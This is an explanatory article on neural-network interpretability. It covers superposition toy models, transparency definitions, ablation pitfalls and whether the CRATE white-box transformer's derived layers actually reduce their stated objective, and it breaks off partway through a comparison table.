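# Why knowing each layer's equations may not reveal what a neural network computes

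## What it means to know a network's equations

An artificial neural network is a mathematical function that turns an input, such as an image or a passage of text, into an output, such as a label or a guess at the next word. It works in steps called layers, each of which takes in a list of numbers, transforms it by a fixed rule and passes the result on. People write the rules but leave many adjustable numbers in them, billions in a large language model. A training procedure sets these numbers automatically, changing them little by little until the outputs fit a set of examples. People usually can't tell what the trained network will do by inspecting them. Interpretability is the field of research that tries to explain how these numbers produce the network's behavior.

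Some researchers try to close the gap between knowing a network's equations and knowing what it computes by changing how the network is designed. They derive each layer from a stated mathematical goal, so that every step has a known purpose, or they train networks in which only a few parts are in use. Whether such a network is easier to understand depends on what counts as understanding, because someone can understand a network in one sense but not in another.

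### Layers, weights and activations

*Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* (Ivanitskiy, Jasper and colleagues, 2026) describes building a network in two steps: fixing an architecture, which specifies the form of every step of the computation, and then optimizing the numbers inside it. A layer's form, before training fills in the numbers, is its operator, and the numbers are its weights. A common operator multiplies the incoming list of numbers by a matrix of weights, adds a second list of weights (the bias) and applies ReLU, which keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero. Each entry of the resulting list is a neuron, and its value on a particular input is its activation. The weights stay fixed once training ends, while activations change with the input.

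Most language models are transformers. A transformer splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and carries a long vector for each token, called the residual stream, from the first layer to the last. Each layer reads the stream, computes something and adds the result back in. Attention layers, which move information between tokens, alternate with multilayer perceptron (MLP) layers, which work on each token separately. Before a layer reads the stream, layer normalization usually subtracts the vector's mean, divides by its standard deviation and rescales each entry by a trained weight. This formula is short, but the effect of any single entry depends on all the others because they share the divisor.

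Entries of the residual stream are usually called channels. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) reserved the word "neuron" for entries that the architecture singles out, typically by applying an activation function such as ReLU to each entry separately. The architecture does little to single out channels. If one rotated the whole residual stream and adjusted the surrounding weights to match, the channels would be entirely different but the model would be the same, apart from small effects of layer normalization. So there is no particular reason to expect one channel to mean one thing, whereas there is some reason, though no guarantee, to expect this of a neuron with a ReLU.

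### Form, weights and behavior

A person may know the form of each operator, or the trained weights, or a description that predicts the network's behavior. A network of one line is enough to pull the three apart:

y = ReLU(ax) + ReLU(bx)

Someone who knows only this form, and not the values of a and b, cannot say what the network does. If a and b are both 1, it doubles positive numbers and returns 0 for negative ones. If a is 1 and b is −1, it returns the absolute value of x. Someone who knows that the weights are 1 and −1 can work out the output for any input without noticing that the network just drops the minus sign. A person who has watched only its inputs and outputs can give that description without knowing either weight.

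Knowing the form of the equations and the weights gives mechanism-level transparency, which means knowing what operations the model performs. Behavior-level transparency is the ability to predict what the model will do on new inputs and explain why. The weights determine every output, so anyone who has them can find the output for any single input by running the model. But running it on the inputs one happens to think of does not show what it will do on the rest, or explain why.

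A minute's thought is enough to get from the one-line network's equation to what it computes. Lillicrap and Kording (2019), in *What does it mean to understand a neural network?*, argued that there may be no comparable way to do this for large networks. They noted that fewer than 100 lines of code define a network that can learn to recognize objects, and that students learn to understand those lines. Describing the same network after training takes millions of weights. Anyone can inspect every weight and elementary operation, but still nobody could say how the network told a cat from a dog. Their explanation was that what such a network learns may not compress into a short description. Tic-tac-toe has 255,168 possible games, but a player who follows three rules never loses. They knew of no similarly short list of rules for Go, and a network that plays Go well has to contain the game's complexity.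 Much of what an image classifier learns is likewise a collection of particular facts that no formula generates, such as that balloons are made of rubber or foil and that children or clowns often hold them.

Lillicrap and Kording presented this as a conjecture and allowed that someone might yet find an intermediate language that describes trained networks briefly. Their argument also concerns complete descriptions, and a partial one may still predict a good deal. But it does show that deriving a layer helps explain the part of the network that already had a short description, while the weights, which need a long one, still come from the data.

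In *From Mechanistic to Compositional Interpretability*, Gauderis, Dooms and colleagues (2026) start from the same observation, that complete knowledge of a network's low-level components leaves its behavior opaque. They add that the boundaries between layers need not match the units that make the network's computation understandable. Researchers have traced single computations across several layers, and one can often rewrite several layers as one, or one as several, without changing the function the network computes.

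### Three senses of "transparent"

People often call a model transparent without specifying what kind of knowledge they mean. *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* (Lipton, 2016) distinguishes three senses of "transparent" that later authors adopted.

A model is simulatable if a person can use its input and weights to work through every calculation in reasonable time. This depends more on the model's size than on its type. Lipton pointed out that a linear model with very many inputs, or a deep decision tree, may be harder to simulate than a compact neural network, and concluded that not even linear models are intrinsically interpretable.

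A model is decomposable if each input, weight and calculation has an intuitive explanation. A decision tree may be decomposable, since a node can represent all patients whose blood pressure exceeds a certain value, for example. Such explanations can be fragile. The weight that links vaccination to flu risk may be positive or negative depending on whether the model also includes the patient's age as an input.

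Lipton uses "algorithmic transparency" to mean transparency of the training procedure. For a linear model, one can prove that training will reach a unique solution, even on a dataset nobody has seen yet. He wrote in 2016 that deep learning had no such guarantee.

The meaning of "algorithmic transparency" has since changed. *Principles and Practice of Explainable Machine Learning* (2020) applies the term to the procedure by which a model generates its output, and requires only that a user can inspect the model through mathematical analysis. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (2026) similarly uses it to mean a fully open mathematical process from input to output. The widely used taxonomy in *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (2019) nests the three senses, so that every simulatable model is also decomposable and algorithmically transparent. This nesting fails under Lipton's definitions,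 because a network small enough to work through by hand may come from a training run about which nobody can prove anything.

A layer derived from an objective, such as those of the transformer CRATE, offers little transparency in Lipton's sense. It is not simulatable, because a derivation does not reduce the number of multiplications. It is not algorithmically transparent, because knowing what the operator does to its input does not tell us which weights training will settle on. It is only partly decomposable, because of the inputs, weights and calculation, only the calculation has an explanation. The individual weights have none, and the inputs to a middle layer are the previous layer's unlabeled activations. A derived layer easily meets the later definition of algorithmic transparency, but so does every ordinary network whose code and weights are public, which suggests that this definition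 is too weak to separate the two.

### Three features in two dimensions

The missing labels would name features, which are properties of the input that the network represents, such as "inside a quotation" or "contains a dog". Elhage and colleagues considered several stricter definitions but didn't commit to any. Their working hypothesis was that each feature corresponds to a direction in the space of activations, and that an input with several features produces the sum of their directions, each scaled by the feature's strength.

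A network would be easier to interpret if each neuron responded to only one feature, which is called being monosemantic. Many neurons in real networks are polysemantic, meaning that they respond to several unrelated features. The best-known explanation is superposition, in which a network represents more features than it has dimensions by storing them as overlapping directions.

The smallest flat example puts three features into two dimensions. Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, use it in their survey of the subject, and Ivanitskiy and colleagues use the same three vectors to store red, green and blue. Give the features the directions

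w₁ = (1, 0), w₂ = (−0.5, 0.87), w₃ = (−0.5, −0.87),

which have length 1 and stand 120 degrees apart (0.87 is half the square root of 3, rounded). Let W be the matrix with these three columns. The network first computes two hidden activations, h = Wx, from the three feature strengths in x. It then tries to get the strengths back by computing ReLU(Wᵀh), where Wᵀ is W with rows and columns exchanged. Each entry of Wᵀh measures how far h points in the direction of one feature.

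| Active features | Input x | Hidden h | Wᵀh | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1, 0, 0) | (1, 0) | (1, −0.5, −0.5) | (1, 0, 0) |
| 2 | (0, 1, 0) | (−0.5, 0.87) | (−0.5, 1, −0.5) | (0, 1, 0) |
| 1 and 2 | (1, 1, 0) | (0.5, 0.87) | (0.5, 0.5, −1) | (0.5, 0.5, 0) |
| 1, 2 and 3 | (1, 1, 1) | (0, 0) | (0, 0, 0) | (0, 0, 0) |

When one feature is active, the overlaps produce two false readings of −0.5. ReLU sets both to zero, so the network recovers the input exactly. When two features are active, the output contains the right pair, but at half strength. When all three are active at equal strength, they cancel, and the output is the same as when none are active.

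The last two failures differ in whether the input can be recovered. Ivanitskiy and colleagues point out that if at most two features are ever active, each hidden vector corresponds to exactly one input, so a better readout than ReLU could restore the features' full strengths. With three active features, that information is lost. In their color version, for example, a dark red and a salmon pink map to the same point.

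The first hidden neuron has an activation of 1 for feature 1 and −0.5 for features 2 and 3. It responds to all three, and a reading of −0.5 could mean either feature 2 or feature 3. All six encoder weights are known and the operators take one line to write, but this neuron still has no single meaning. The list of feature directions explains its responses, and that list is available here because the example starts from it. Shi and colleagues stress that the features in a trained network are usually unknown, so one has to estimate both the features and their directions.

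Polysemantic neurons do not prove superposition, however. If two neurons each represent one feature and both feature directions are rotated by 45 degrees, each neuron responds to both features. The directions are still perpendicular, so rotating them back loses nothing. Shi and colleagues also review results in which polysemantic neurons arose in networks that had enough neurons to give each feature its own, because random starting weights happened to assign several features to one neuron. They note that nobody has measured how much each cause contributes in a real trained model.

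### When superposition arises

In 2022, Elhage and colleagues showed that superposition can happen and worked out when it does. They trained small networks of the form ReLU(WᵀWx + b), where b is a bias, on synthetic inputs. Each feature was absent with a set probability and otherwise took a random strength between 0 and 1, and some features counted more than others in the score. Without the ReLU, superposition never appeared. A network with five hidden dimensions and 20 features stored the five most important and dropped the rest. Adding the ReLU changed nothing when most features were present most of the time. Once features became rare, the network began to store extra ones as overlapping directions, starting with the less important.

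A small calculation by Shi and colleagues shows why the rarity of features matters. Suppose a network has one dimension for two features, each of which is independently 1 with probability p and 0 otherwise. The network can store one feature and always guess 0 for the other, which gives an expected squared error of p. Or it can store them in opposite directions, as +1 and −1, and use ReLU to separate them. This fails only when both features are present, because they cancel and both are lost, so the expected error is 2p². Sharing the dimension therefore gives a lower error whenever p is below one half. If each feature occurs once in a hundred inputs, sharing reduces the error from 0.01 to 0.0002. The ReLU is essential because a linear readout of the shared dimension never explains more than half of either feature's variation.

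The 2022 networks switched abruptly between these strategies, and Elhage and colleagues compared the switch to a phase change in physics. The networks' features settled into regular shapes: opposite pairs, pentagons, tetrahedra and, for three equally important features in two dimensions, the triangle above. When the researchers also put a ReLU on the hidden layer, giving it proper neurons, the neurons went from monosemantic to polysemantic as the features became rarer. They said it was very unclear how much of this would carry over to real networks.

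Ivanitskiy and colleagues later proved that when the directions are well spread, the ReLU readout correctly identifies the active features for almost all random inputs, up to a limit of order d/log n active features, where d is the number of dimensions and n the total number of features. If the readout has to work for every combination, the limit drops to about the square root of d. For 50 features spread as evenly as possible over 25 dimensions, their formula guarantees a correct readout of up to three active features, although they also show a case in which the readout identifies six. An account that holds on typical inputs may therefore fail on unusual ones, even in a model this simple.

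Storing features also takes fewer dimensions than computing with them. Shi and colleagues report a result by Adler and Shavit (2024) on families of simple logical tasks. The number of dimensions needed to store the answers grows only with the logarithm of the number of answers, but a network with a fixed number of layers that can compute any task in the family needs a width that grows at least as fast as the square root of that number.

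Overlap can help a network when its inputs are correlated, although the 2022 account treats it mainly as noise that the network has to filter out. In *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry*, Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues (2026) trained similar small networks on real text, recording which of 10,000 common words occurred in each passage. If "December" is present, "Christmas" is more likely, so a direction that partly activates both improves the reconstruction. In tightly compressed networks, and in networks whose training penalized large weights, the words formed clusters by meaning. The months lay in a circle. Researchers had already found both patterns in language models, but the 2022 account did not explain either. The same operator, ReLU(WᵀWx + b), therefore produces triangles or a circle of months depending on the data.

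### Sparsity, ablation and faithfulness

So far, "sparse" has described features that rarely occur in the data, but it can also describe the network itself. Activation sparsity means that only a few neurons are nonzero on any one input, and which ones they are varies between inputs. Weight sparsity means that most weights are zero on every input, so most of the possible connections don't exist. A network can have either kind of sparsity without the other, because its neurons can be active with few connections or inactive with many.

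According to *Scaling Monosemanticity* (2026), first published in 2024, the toy models prompted efforts to undo superposition after training, usually with a sparse autoencoder. This is a second network that learns to rewrite the activations of the first as a sum of a few directions, chosen for each input from a much longer list. Its training rewards accurate reconstruction with few directions. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) caution in *Position* that this yields one workable set of directions without showing that they are the model's own concepts.

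That caution is about faithfulness, the degree to which an explanation matches how the model reaches its output. Gauderis and colleagues distinguish behavioral faithfulness, where the explanation and the model give the same outputs, from explanatory faithfulness, where their intermediate steps also match. For example, saying that the one-line network with weights 1 and −1 squares its input and takes the square root is only behaviorally faithful, because the network reaches the same outputs by different steps.

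A common test is ablation, which replaces a part's activation with zero or its average to see what changes. If the output changes, the part mattered to that output under that replacement. Joshi and colleagues warn that this does not show that the behavior is located in that part. In the triangle example, which has only two hidden neurons, setting the first to zero removes feature 1 from the output entirely, while features 2 and 3, each presented alone, keep three quarters of their strength. Someone who ran the test only on inputs with feature 1 would conclude that this neuron is the detector for feature 1. Researchers call this an interpretability illusion, an explanation that passes its tests but misdescribes the network.

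## A transformer derived from an objective

CRATE is a transformer whose layers all come from one mathematical objective. Researchers at the University of California, Berkeley and several other institutions published it in 2023, and it is the fullest attempt so far to derive a transformer instead of designing one by trial and error. They derived the layers from the objective by unrolling, which turns each step of an iterative algorithm into one layer of a network. Unrolling began with ISTA, a signal-processing algorithm, and half of every CRATE layer is a step of ISTA.

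### Turning an algorithm into layers

ISTA, the iterative shrinkage-thresholding algorithm, solves a problem called sparse coding: describing a signal as a sum of a few patterns from a given collection. Let y be the signal and let the columns of a matrix D, the dictionary, be the patterns. The aim is to find a list of coefficients x, most of them zero, for which Dx is close to y. The usual method is to minimize

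½‖y − Dx‖² + λ‖x‖₁

The first term is the squared error of the reconstruction. The second is the sum of the coefficients' absolute values, and the number λ sets how much sparsity counts. If coefficients cannot be negative, ISTA repeats this step:

new x = ReLU(x + ηDᵀ(y − Dx) − ηλ)

The term y − Dx is the part of the signal that the current coefficients do not reconstruct. Multiplying it by Dᵀ measures how well each pattern matches that remainder, and the step size η sets the size of the correction. Subtracting ηλ and applying ReLU then sets weak coefficients to zero.

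The three overlapping directions of the triangle example can serve as a dictionary. When features 1 and 2 were both active, a single ReLU readout returned them at half strength. If ISTA starts from zero with the same hidden vector, (0.5, 0.87), as the signal, and with η = 0.5 and λ = 0.1, the coefficients of features 1 and 2 are 0.2 after one step, 0.35 after two and 0.46 after three. They approach 0.8 rather than 1 because of the penalty. The third coefficient stays at zero.

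Each step of ISTA multiplies by matrices, subtracts a constant and applies a threshold, much as a network layer does. According to *Algorithm Unrolling* (Monga, Li and Eldar, 2019), Karol Gregor and Yann LeCun were the first to use this similarity, in 2010. They turned a fixed number of steps into layers and trained the matrices on examples. Their network, Learned ISTA, reached a given level of performance about 20 times faster than an accelerated version of ISTA.

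Monga and colleagues regard a trained network of this kind as an algorithm with optimized parameters, and therefore as interpretable. They also report that the network can perform considerably better if it departs slightly from the algorithm, for example by using different matrices in each layer. But such departures weaken the interpretation. An ISTA step uses the same dictionary twice, once to reconstruct the signal and once to correct the coefficients. If training adjusts the two copies separately, the layer may not be an ISTA step for any dictionary.

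### The objective

Unrolled networks were long uncompetitive on large image datasets. An earlier network from the Berkeley group, ReduNet, needed expensive matrix inverses in every layer, and its inventors could only verify it on small datasets. Yu, Buchanan and colleagues (2023), in *White-Box Transformers via Sparse Rate Reduction*, combined ReduNet's objective with sparsity. CRATE's layers are meant to increase the result, which they call the sparse rate reduction:

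R(Z) − Rᶜ(Z; U) − λ‖Z‖₀

Z is a table with one column of d numbers for each of the N tokens. In an image model, a token is a small square patch of the picture.

The first term, R(Z), is the coding rate. It estimates how many bits it takes to record all the tokens to within an error of ε, treating them as samples from a single bell-shaped cloud centered on zero:

R(Z) = ½ log det(I + (d/Nε²) ZZᵀ)

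I is the identity matrix, and the determinant (det) measures volume. The rate is therefore high when the tokens spread out in many directions.

The second term, Rᶜ, applies the same measure within K subspaces, which are flat, low-dimensional slices through the origin. The columns of a matrix Uₖ are p perpendicular directions that span subspace k, so UₖᵀZ gives the tokens' coordinates inside it. Rᶜ is the sum of the coding rates of these K sets of coordinates, with p in place of d. Because Rᶜ is subtracted, the objective is higher when the coordinates within the subspaces are more compact.

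The third term, ‖Z‖₀, is the number of nonzero entries in Z.

An example with two tokens in two dimensions shows what each term contributes. The two subspaces are the horizontal and vertical axes, ε = 0.1, and logarithms are to base 2.

| Tokens | R | Rᶜ | R − Rᶜ | Nonzero entries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) and (1, 0) | 3.8 | 3.3 | 0.5 | 2 |
| (1, 0) and (0, 1) | 6.7 | 5.7 | 1.0 | 2 |
| (0.71, 0.71) and (0.71, 0.71) | 3.8 | 5.7 | −1.8 | 4 |
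| (0.71, 0.71) and (−0.71, 0.71) | 6.7 | 5.7 | 1.0 | 4 |

Two tokens in different subspaces score best, two copies of a token that lies along an axis score lower, and two copies of a token that lies between the subspaces score worst. Turning the second pair by 45 degrees gives the third. These two pairs have the same rate reduction, so the third scores worse only because its tokens have more nonzero entries.

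The sparsity term therefore makes individual channels matter in a way they don't in an ordinary residual stream, which can be rotated without changing the model. CRATE also applies a ReLU to every channel at the end of each layer, so its channels are neurons in the strict sense used by Elhage and colleagues.

The derivation assumes this objective without justifying it. The objective expresses Yu and colleagues' view that a good representation is compressed, sparse and made of flat pieces. All three terms describe the geometry of the tokens and ignore what the tokens depict, so a high score does not by itself mean that a channel or subspace corresponds to anything a person would recognize.

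### From compression to attention

Optimizing the whole objective at once is difficult, so each CRATE layer works in two steps. The first step is meant to reduce Rᶜ, and the second makes the tokens sparser and is meant to keep R high.

The first step is gradient descent, which changes Z a little in the direction that reduces Rᶜ fastest. With β = p/(Nε²), the gradient is the sum over all subspaces of

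βUₖUₖᵀZ (I + β(UₖᵀZ)ᵀ(UₖᵀZ))⁻¹

The matrix (UₖᵀZ)ᵀ(UₖᵀZ) has one row and one column per token, and each entry measures how similar two tokens are inside subspace k. Yu and colleagues make three approximations to turn this expression into something like attention:

1. They replace the inverse, (I + A)⁻¹, with I − A, which is cheap to compute but accurate only when A is small.
2. They apply a softmax to the similarities, which turns each column into positive weights that add up to 1. Their reason is that a token should be compressed only together with tokens from its own subspace.
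3. They assume that the subspaces are nearly perpendicular and that the tokens lie close to them, so that projecting the tokens onto all the subspaces and adding up the results gives back roughly the original tokens.

What remains for each subspace is

SSA(Z; Uₖ) = UₖᵀZ softmax((UₖᵀZ)ᵀ(UₖᵀZ))

This replaces each token's coordinates with a weighted average of all the tokens' coordinates, in which similar tokens usually count most. Suppose three tokens have coordinates 2, 1.5 and −1 in a one-dimensional subspace. Their weighted averages are 1.86, 1.82 and −0.69, so the first two are now nearly equal. The full operator, multi-head subspace self-attention (MSSA), computes these averages in every subspace, maps each result back through that subspace's Uₖ and adds them up.

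The derived update moves each token part of the way toward its average:

(1 − κβ)Z + κβ MSSA(Z)

where κ is the step size. With both weights at one half and β = 1, the first two tokens in the example move to 1.93 and 1.66.

Attention in a standard transformer has nearly the same form as MSSA. Each standard head uses three trained matrices. The query and key matrices determine how much one token draws on another, and the value matrix determines what information moves. In MSSA, each head corresponds to one subspace and uses the single matrix Uₖᵀ in place of all three, so the similarity between two tokens before the softmax is the same in both directions. In a standard head it can differ. The computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton had already suggested making the three matrices equal, and Yu and colleagues say that their derivation confirms his idea mathematically.

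They also derive a similar formula from denoising. Suppose that a single token is a point on one of the subspaces plus a little random noise. The best estimate of the clean point is then approximately a weighted sum of the token's projections onto the subspaces, with weights from a softmax of the projections' squared lengths. This formula differs from MSSA in that its softmax compares subspaces rather than tokens, but it gives a second reason to expect projections and a softmax in a network that removes noise from its tokens.

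### From sparsity to a thresholding step

The second half of the layer works on the remaining terms, R(Z) − λ‖Z‖₀. The gradient of R again contains a matrix inverse, and this time Yu and colleagues avoid it by changing the problem. They introduce a square dictionary D whose columns are nearly perpendicular and look for sparser tokens that reproduce the compressed ones when multiplied by D. Multiplying by such a matrix is almost a rotation and hardly changes the coding rate, so they can leave R out. This turns the problem into sparse coding, with the compressed tokens Z′ as the signal. The layer then performs one step of ISTA, starting from Z′ itself:

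Z″ = ReLU(Z′ + ηDᵀ(Z′ − DZ′) − ηλ)

In the standard settings, η and λ are both 0.1. If the columns of D are exactly perpendicular with length 1, the formula simplifies to ReLU(0.9Z′ + 0.1DᵀZ′ − 0.01). Before the threshold, one step therefore moves the tokens only a tenth of the way toward their coordinates in the dictionary.

This step replaces the MLP in a standard transformer. Yu and colleagues acknowledge that it follows only loosely from the objective, describing the switch to sparse coding as simple and reliable but "not backed up by rigorous theoretical justification". Their appendix contains a stricter derivation. It assumes that the tokens are all perpendicular to one another, which they expect to be roughly true before training, and leads to a similar operator that drops the direct copy of Z′. A network with that operator classified 68.6% of images correctly on ImageNet-1K, a standard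 set of photographs in 1,000 categories, compared with 70.8% for the usual version.

### What training supplies

The derivation determines the form of the operators: one projection per head, a softmax over similarities, and a thresholded step with a single dictionary. It doesn't determine the subspaces U or the dictionaries D, which start out random and are learned separately for each layer during training. The researchers choose the number of layers and heads, the step size and the penalty.

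Yu and colleagues describe this division as a separation between forward optimization and backward learning. When the network processes an image, U and D stay fixed, and each layer changes the tokens to improve the objective. Training changes U and D to reduce the errors in the network's output. Yu and colleagues interpret each layer's U as a learned model of how the tokens entering that layer are distributed. In a longer version of the paper, they argue that training on many different tasks would fit these models well, so the layers should compress and sparsify the tokens whatever the task.

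That is a hypothesis about training, since the sparse rate reduction is not part of what training minimizes. For image classification, training minimizes the usual penalty for assigning a low probability to the correct label. The published code treats each Uₖ as an ordinary weight matrix and does not force its columns to be perpendicular. Yu and colleagues found afterwards that the learned subspaces were approximately perpendicular to one another, especially in later layers, and that the compression and sparsity measures mostly improved from layer to layer.

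The layers also differ from the steps of ISTA in what they optimize. Every ISTA step reduces the same quantity because the dictionary never changes, but each CRATE layer has its own subspaces and so its own version of Rᶜ. The stated reason is that each layer receives differently distributed tokens and needs its own description of them. As a result, even if every layer optimized its own objective perfectly, the network as a whole would not be descending a single fixed function.

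The working model also leaves out the derivation's weights. The derived update multiplies the old tokens by 1 − κβ and the attention output by κβ before adding them, but the actual layer just adds them. With plain addition, the two similar tokens in the earlier example would end up at 3.86 and 3.32, which are closer together only relative to their size.

The second departure affects accuracy more visibly. In the derivation, each head's result returns to the token through the same Uₖ that extracted it. The working model replaces these return matrices with one freely trained matrix, W. The original paper says this is simpler to implement, and the longer version adds that it greatly speeds up training. With W, a head can read from one subspace and write to any other direction, as a standard attention head can, and the result need not resemble a gradient step on Rᶜ. The reported performance therefore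 comes from a model that does not quite match the derivation. Restoring the derived form lowered accuracy on ImageNet-1K from 70.8% to 63.3%.

### The authors' case

Yu and colleagues call CRATE "mathematically fully interpretable". The longer paper defines a white-box network as one in which "the motivation and structure of each network layer is well understood". The claim is reasonable by this definition for the layers as derived, and knowing each layer's purpose gives researchers something to measure inside the network. But the definition covers only the form of the layers, not the values that training gives U, D and W.

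The paper also aims to show that a transformer can be designed this way without losing much accuracy. It compares CRATE with the vision transformer (ViT), the standard transformer for images, by training both on ImageNet-1K and then adapting them to smaller datasets.

| Model | Weights (millions) | ImageNet-1K | CIFAR-100 | Oxford Pets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CRATE-Tiny | 6.1 | 66.7% | 78.9% | 81.4% |
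| ViT-Tiny | 5.7 | 71.5% | 81.8% | 88.5% |
| CRATE-Base | 22.8 | 70.8% | 82.7% | 85.3% |
| ViT-Small | 22.1 | 72.4% | 83.2% | 88.6% |
| CRATE-Large | 77.6 | 71.3% | 83.6% | 87.4% |

With about 22 million weights, CRATE's accuracy is within two points of ViT's on ImageNet-1K and slightly higher on a dataset of flowers. It compares less well at other sizes. The smallest CRATE trails by almost five points, and the largest does no better on ImageNet-1K than a ViT with less than a tenth as many weights. CRATE's designers stressed that they made the simplest choice at every stage and did not claim that the design was optimal.

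Their most striking evidence comes from attention maps. An image classifier of this type predicts the label from an extra token, the class token. The attention between this token and the image patches can be drawn as a heat map over the image. Researchers already knew that such maps outline objects in a ViT trained with DINO, an elaborate method that uses no labels, but not in a ViT trained on ordinary classification. Yu, Chu and colleagues (2023), in *Emergence of Segmentation with Minimalistic White-Box Transformers*, found that CRATE's maps outline objects after ordinary classification training, even though the training data didn't mark where the objects were.

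To measure this, they turned the maps into masks and compared them with correct masks from a standard dataset, PASCAL VOC 2012. The score is the area two masks share as a percentage of the total area they cover, so a perfect match scores 100. For each model, they used the attention head that segmented best. The small CRATE scored 23.9, compared with 14.1 for a small ViT trained the same way and 27.0 for one trained with DINO. They then swapped out each half of the layer separately and added a second test, which scores how well a model's internal representations locate objects in the COCO dataset.

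| Attention | Second half of the layer | Mask score (VOC) | Detection score (COCO) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | MLP | 14.1 | 0.0 |
| Standard | ISTA | 18.4 | 0.0 |
| MSSA | MLP | 22.0 | 0.2 |
| MSSA | ISTA | 23.9 | 0.8 |

Most of the improvement in the masks comes from MSSA, while the detection score depends on both parts. This is good evidence that the design changes what the network represents, because the data and training were the same in all four cases. It is weaker evidence for the derivation. The objective contains no term for objects, although Yu and colleagues see a connection between compressing similar tokens and grouping patches that belong together. The DINO result also shows that an ordinary ViT can produce better outlines with different training. All these scores, including the COCO score, are out of 100 and are low in absolute terms.

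Individual heads also appeared to have meanings. The researchers ran an image of a horse through CRATE, picked four heads that looked meaningful and viewed the same heads on other images. One attended to animals' legs, and the others attended to bodies, faces and ears. Because the researchers picked these heads by eye, the result shows that some heads track body parts but not how many do. A map of where a head attends also doesn't show how the network uses that information to choose a label.

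### Scaling up

Enlarging the original CRATE from 22.8 to 77.6 million weights improved its accuracy by only half a point. Yang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling White-Box Transformers for Vision*, suspected the ISTA half of the layer, since the MLP that it replaces has eight times as many weights. Their version, CRATE-α, changes this half in three ways. They tested each change on a model with coarse patches, 32 pixels wide, which started at 68.5% on ImageNet-1K:

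- A dictionary with four times as many patterns as there are channels added 5.3 points. The layer performs two ISTA steps from zero to find a sparse code A and then converts it back into a token as DA.
- A second trained matrix, E, for the conversion back added 2.0 points. The output is then EA, which need not reconstruct the token.
- Adding this output to the incoming token, instead of replacing the token with it, contributed another 0.7.

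With 8-pixel patches, the base model reached 83.2% and the large one 85.1%. With 16-pixel patches, the base model scored 81.2%, compared with the 84.0% that Yang and colleagues cite for a ViT of that type. They also trained a larger CRATE-α to match images with text. It correctly classified 72.3% of ImageNet images without training on the labels, 2.5 points more than the next size down, but a ViT they trained for comparison did better. On COCO segmentation, the base and large models scored 1.1 and 1.4, compared with 1.0 for the original CRATE and 0.4 for a ViT.

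Yang and colleagues maintain that the changes preserve CRATE's mathematical interpretability. The sparse code does still come from ISTA steps. But each change also brings the layer closer to a standard transformer. If the block stopped after its first ISTA step, it would compute

Z′ + E ReLU(ηDᵀZ′ − ηλ)

which is an ordinary MLP with a residual connection and identical biases. The purpose of the step has shifted too. The original layer made the tokens themselves sparse, whereas CRATE-α has a sparse code inside each layer and adds the result to tokens that need not be sparse. The channels therefore lose the ReLU that had singled them out, and the neurons are now the entries of A.

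*Principles and Practice of Deep Representation Learning* (Buchanan, Pai and colleagues, 2026), a textbook that first appeared under another title in August 2025, sets out the program's current position. It presents deriving networks from principles as an alternative to the trial and error behind most current AI. While the CRATE papers make a claim about their own architecture, the textbook claims more broadly that convolutional networks, residual networks and transformers "can all be mathematically interpreted as (unrolled) optimization algorithms" that compress data. CRATE's layers were derived from an objective, but for a standard transformer, with its separate query, key and value matrices, the objective is an interpretation of layers that other people had already designed. The 2026 edition also derives a causal version of CRATE for sequential data such as text.

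## Whether the derived layers do what the derivation says

According to CRATE's derivation, the attention step, MSSA, should lower Rᶜ, the coding rate within the subspaces. Anyone with the model can test this by measuring Rᶜ before and after the step. There is no such prediction for an ordinary attention layer, because nobody derived it from a quantity that it should reduce. Hu, Zou and Xu (2024) ran the test in *An In-depth Investigation of Sparse Rate Reduction in Transformer-like Models* and found that the step raises Rᶜ.

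### A compression step that decompresses

One experiment used a stripped-down CRATE with only attention steps. It had 12 layers, 196 tokens, 384 channels and six subspaces of 64 dimensions each. The tokens were drawn from a normal distribution, the subspaces were also random, and the model was untrained. Rᶜ was computed before and after each layer's attention step, using that layer's own subspaces both times. It increased in all 12 layers.

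The step was the literal version of MSSA, which maps each head's output back through Uₖ instead of the freely trained matrix W. Hu and colleagues call a model with this step CRATE-C, where the C stands for "conceptual".

The cause is that the working layer uses only part of the gradient step. Replacing the inverse in the exact gradient with I − A, where A holds the similarities between tokens, gives a step with two parts. The first-order term, from I, pulls every token toward zero and so lowers the rate. The second-order term, from −A, pushes tokens outward, most strongly in directions that many of them share, and its only role is to correct the pull for being too strong. MSSA comes from this second-order term, and the layer adds it to the tokens without the pull.

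The effect appears even with one token with coordinate u in a one-dimensional subspace, when β and the step size are 1 and the softmax is left out. The rate is then ½ ln(1 + u²), and its gradient is u/(1 + u²). The approximation replaces this gradient with u − u³, where u is the first-order term and −u³ the second-order term.

| Step | u, starting from 0.5 | Rate (0.112 before) | u, starting from 2 | Rate (0.805 before) |
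|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact gradient | 0.1 | 0.005 | 1.6 | 0.635 |
| Both terms | 0.125 | 0.008 | 8 | 2.087 |
| Second-order term only | 0.625 | 0.165 | 10 | 2.308 |

Starting from 0.5, the exact step nearly eliminates the rate, and the step with both terms reduces it almost as much. The step with only the second-order term adds u³ to u, which raises the rate by about half.

The softmax makes this worse. With only one token, the softmax weight is always 1, so MSSA returns u unchanged, and adding that output to u doubles it from 0.5 to 1. The rate triples to 0.347. In the 12-layer test, the rate rose with and without the softmax.

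From u = 2, even the step with both terms fails, because it takes u to u³, which is closer to zero than u only when u is between −1 and 1. The study's appendix reports the same result at full size, where the exact gradient lowered the rate across the 12 layers but the approximation with both terms raised it. If the random numbers had a variance of 1, a token's similarity to itself in a 64-dimensional subspace would have been about 64, far too large for an approximation that needs A to be small. The missing term therefore explains why the step fails for small tokens, but for large tokens the approximation fails even with that term included.

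### Whether the weighted update repairs it

Yu and colleagues kept the first-order term in their derivation, where it produces the minus sign in the weighted update, (1 − κβ)Z + κβ MSSA(Z). The working layer omits this term and uses plain addition. Hu and colleagues tested five updates in their 12-layer setup, but none combined the first-order term with the softmax, so the experiment doesn't show how the weighted update behaves.

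The comparison below illustrates the possible steps on the three tokens from the earlier MSSA example (coordinates 2, 1.5 and −1), using β = 1 and κ = ½.

| Step | New coordinates | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2, 1.5, −1 | 1.055 |
| Exact gradient | 1.88, 1.41, −0.94 | 1.001 |
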